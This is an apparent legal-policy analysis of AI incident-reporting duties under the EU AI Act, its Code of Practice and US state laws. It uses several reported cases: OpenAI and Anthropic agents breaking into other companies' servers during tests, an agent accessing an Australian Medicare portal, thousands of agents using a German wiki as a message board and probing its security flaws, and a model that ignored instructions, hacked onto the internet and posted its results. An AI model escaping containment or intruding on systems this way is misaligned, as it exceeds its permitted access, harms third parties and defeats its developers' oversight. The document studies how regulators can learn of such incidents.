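The Commission has also drafted guidance on the same definition for high-risk AI systems. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that under this draft, a breach of fundamental rights counts only if it significantly interferes with those rights on a large scale. The Commission might take a similar approach to models, but the draft wasn't written for them.

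The second outcome applies only if Hugging Face counts as critical infrastructure and the disruption was irreversible. That seems unlikely, since the company detected the intrusion and stopped it. The third depends on whether the agents accessed personal data protected by EU law. KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether they had taken customer or partner data. The fourth depends on whether the losses amounted to serious harm to property, which the Act doesn't quantify.

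The Code of Practice requires signatories to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including a cyberattack, within five days of learning of the model's involvement. OpenAI has signed the Code, and the break-in fits this requirement more clearly than any of the Act's four outcomes.

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The main obstacle to reporting is the research exemption in Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development of a model before its developer places it on the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption puts testing outside the Act's scope.

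The exemption may apply differently to the two OpenAI models. It fits GPT-5.6 Sol poorly if that model was already on the EU market in July. OpenAI was testing the model without the usual safeguards, but the Commission regards later versions of a model as part of the same model's lifecycle.

The other model was unreleased, so the Commission would need a different argument. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents inside the test environment. A better argument is that breaking into another company's servers isn't testing, even if the agents began in a test. But that could make the exemption depend on whether a test environment succeeds in containing the agents.

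The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes an official as saying that OpenAI told the Commission about the break-in before it became public, and that Anthropic did the same for its own incident. Anthropic's models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests. An informal briefing doesn't necessarily mean that a company accepts it had a legal duty to report.

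Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, the AI Office found that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. A request doesn't by itself suggest a violation. According to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026), the Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had sent requests to more than 30 AI providers.

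The reporting duty already applied in July, but the Commission's powers to investigate and fine began only on 2 August (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission could probably penalize a failure to report more easily if it continued after that date than if it ended earlier.

Two other OpenAI incidents suggest that the severity standard is unsettled. In the first, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI systems used a German wiki for software developers as a message board. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to exploit security flaws in the site. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report. For the second incident, known as RubyGems, the Commission said OpenAI had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de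 sécurité conformément aux règles*, which adds that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require one.

### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Access alone, though it may involve a loss of privacy, is not enough for a critical safety incident in any of the three states. If nobody was injured, the access would count only if the agent had also deceived OpenAI in a way that demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

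Even a much worse breach, one of the largest ever, could fall below the harm threshold. If an agent copied the medical records of a million people, the victims would suffer a serious loss of privacy, but probably not a "serious injury" in the statutory sense. A lawyer might argue that the records are intangible property worth more than $1 billion, but personal information doesn't fit easily into a test for damaged or lost property.

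EU law protects privacy as a fundamental right, so the same breach in France could easily be a serious incident. A breach in Australia is less likely to qualify, because Article 3(49) refers to obligations under EU law, which probably don't cover an American company's handling of Australian patients' records. Death, serious harm to someone's health or serious property damage could still qualify. Under the Code of Practice, OpenAI might have to report the access as a cyberattack, but only if the agent entered without permission and the breach was serious.

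Who was running the agent also matters. If an OpenAI research team was running it, the exemption for testing could apply. If a customer was using a released product, that exemption would not apply, but the customer's supervision might take the agent's conduct outside the state category for autonomous cyberattacks. An agent that used a patient's login with the patient's consent might not have carried out an attack at all.

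### Reporting before the harm

Arnold and Llerena criticize the state laws for requiring developers to report an incident only if it reveals deception or a growing danger, because a regulator needs the report to find out whether it does. For large-scale injuries, the government may learn little from the report that it doesn't already know.

They would require reports of unexpected events that reveal advanced hacking or biological capabilities, or failures of safety and security. Theft of a model or loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. Regulators could receive many unimportant reports as a result, but a short report takes little effort, and the laws could keep the narrower categories for more demanding disclosures.

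OpenAI proposed a smaller change in August, when it asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would monitor for conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in. It would also cover the Medicare access if the agent bypassed the portal's security and could reach confidential records.

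OpenAI's proposed test would still miss some warning signs. Most edits to a public wiki don't expose confidential information, even when thousands of agents use the wiki to coordinate. Transformer describes another unreleased OpenAI model that ignored instructions to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub. Those results belonged to OpenAI, so the escape might not have met the test.
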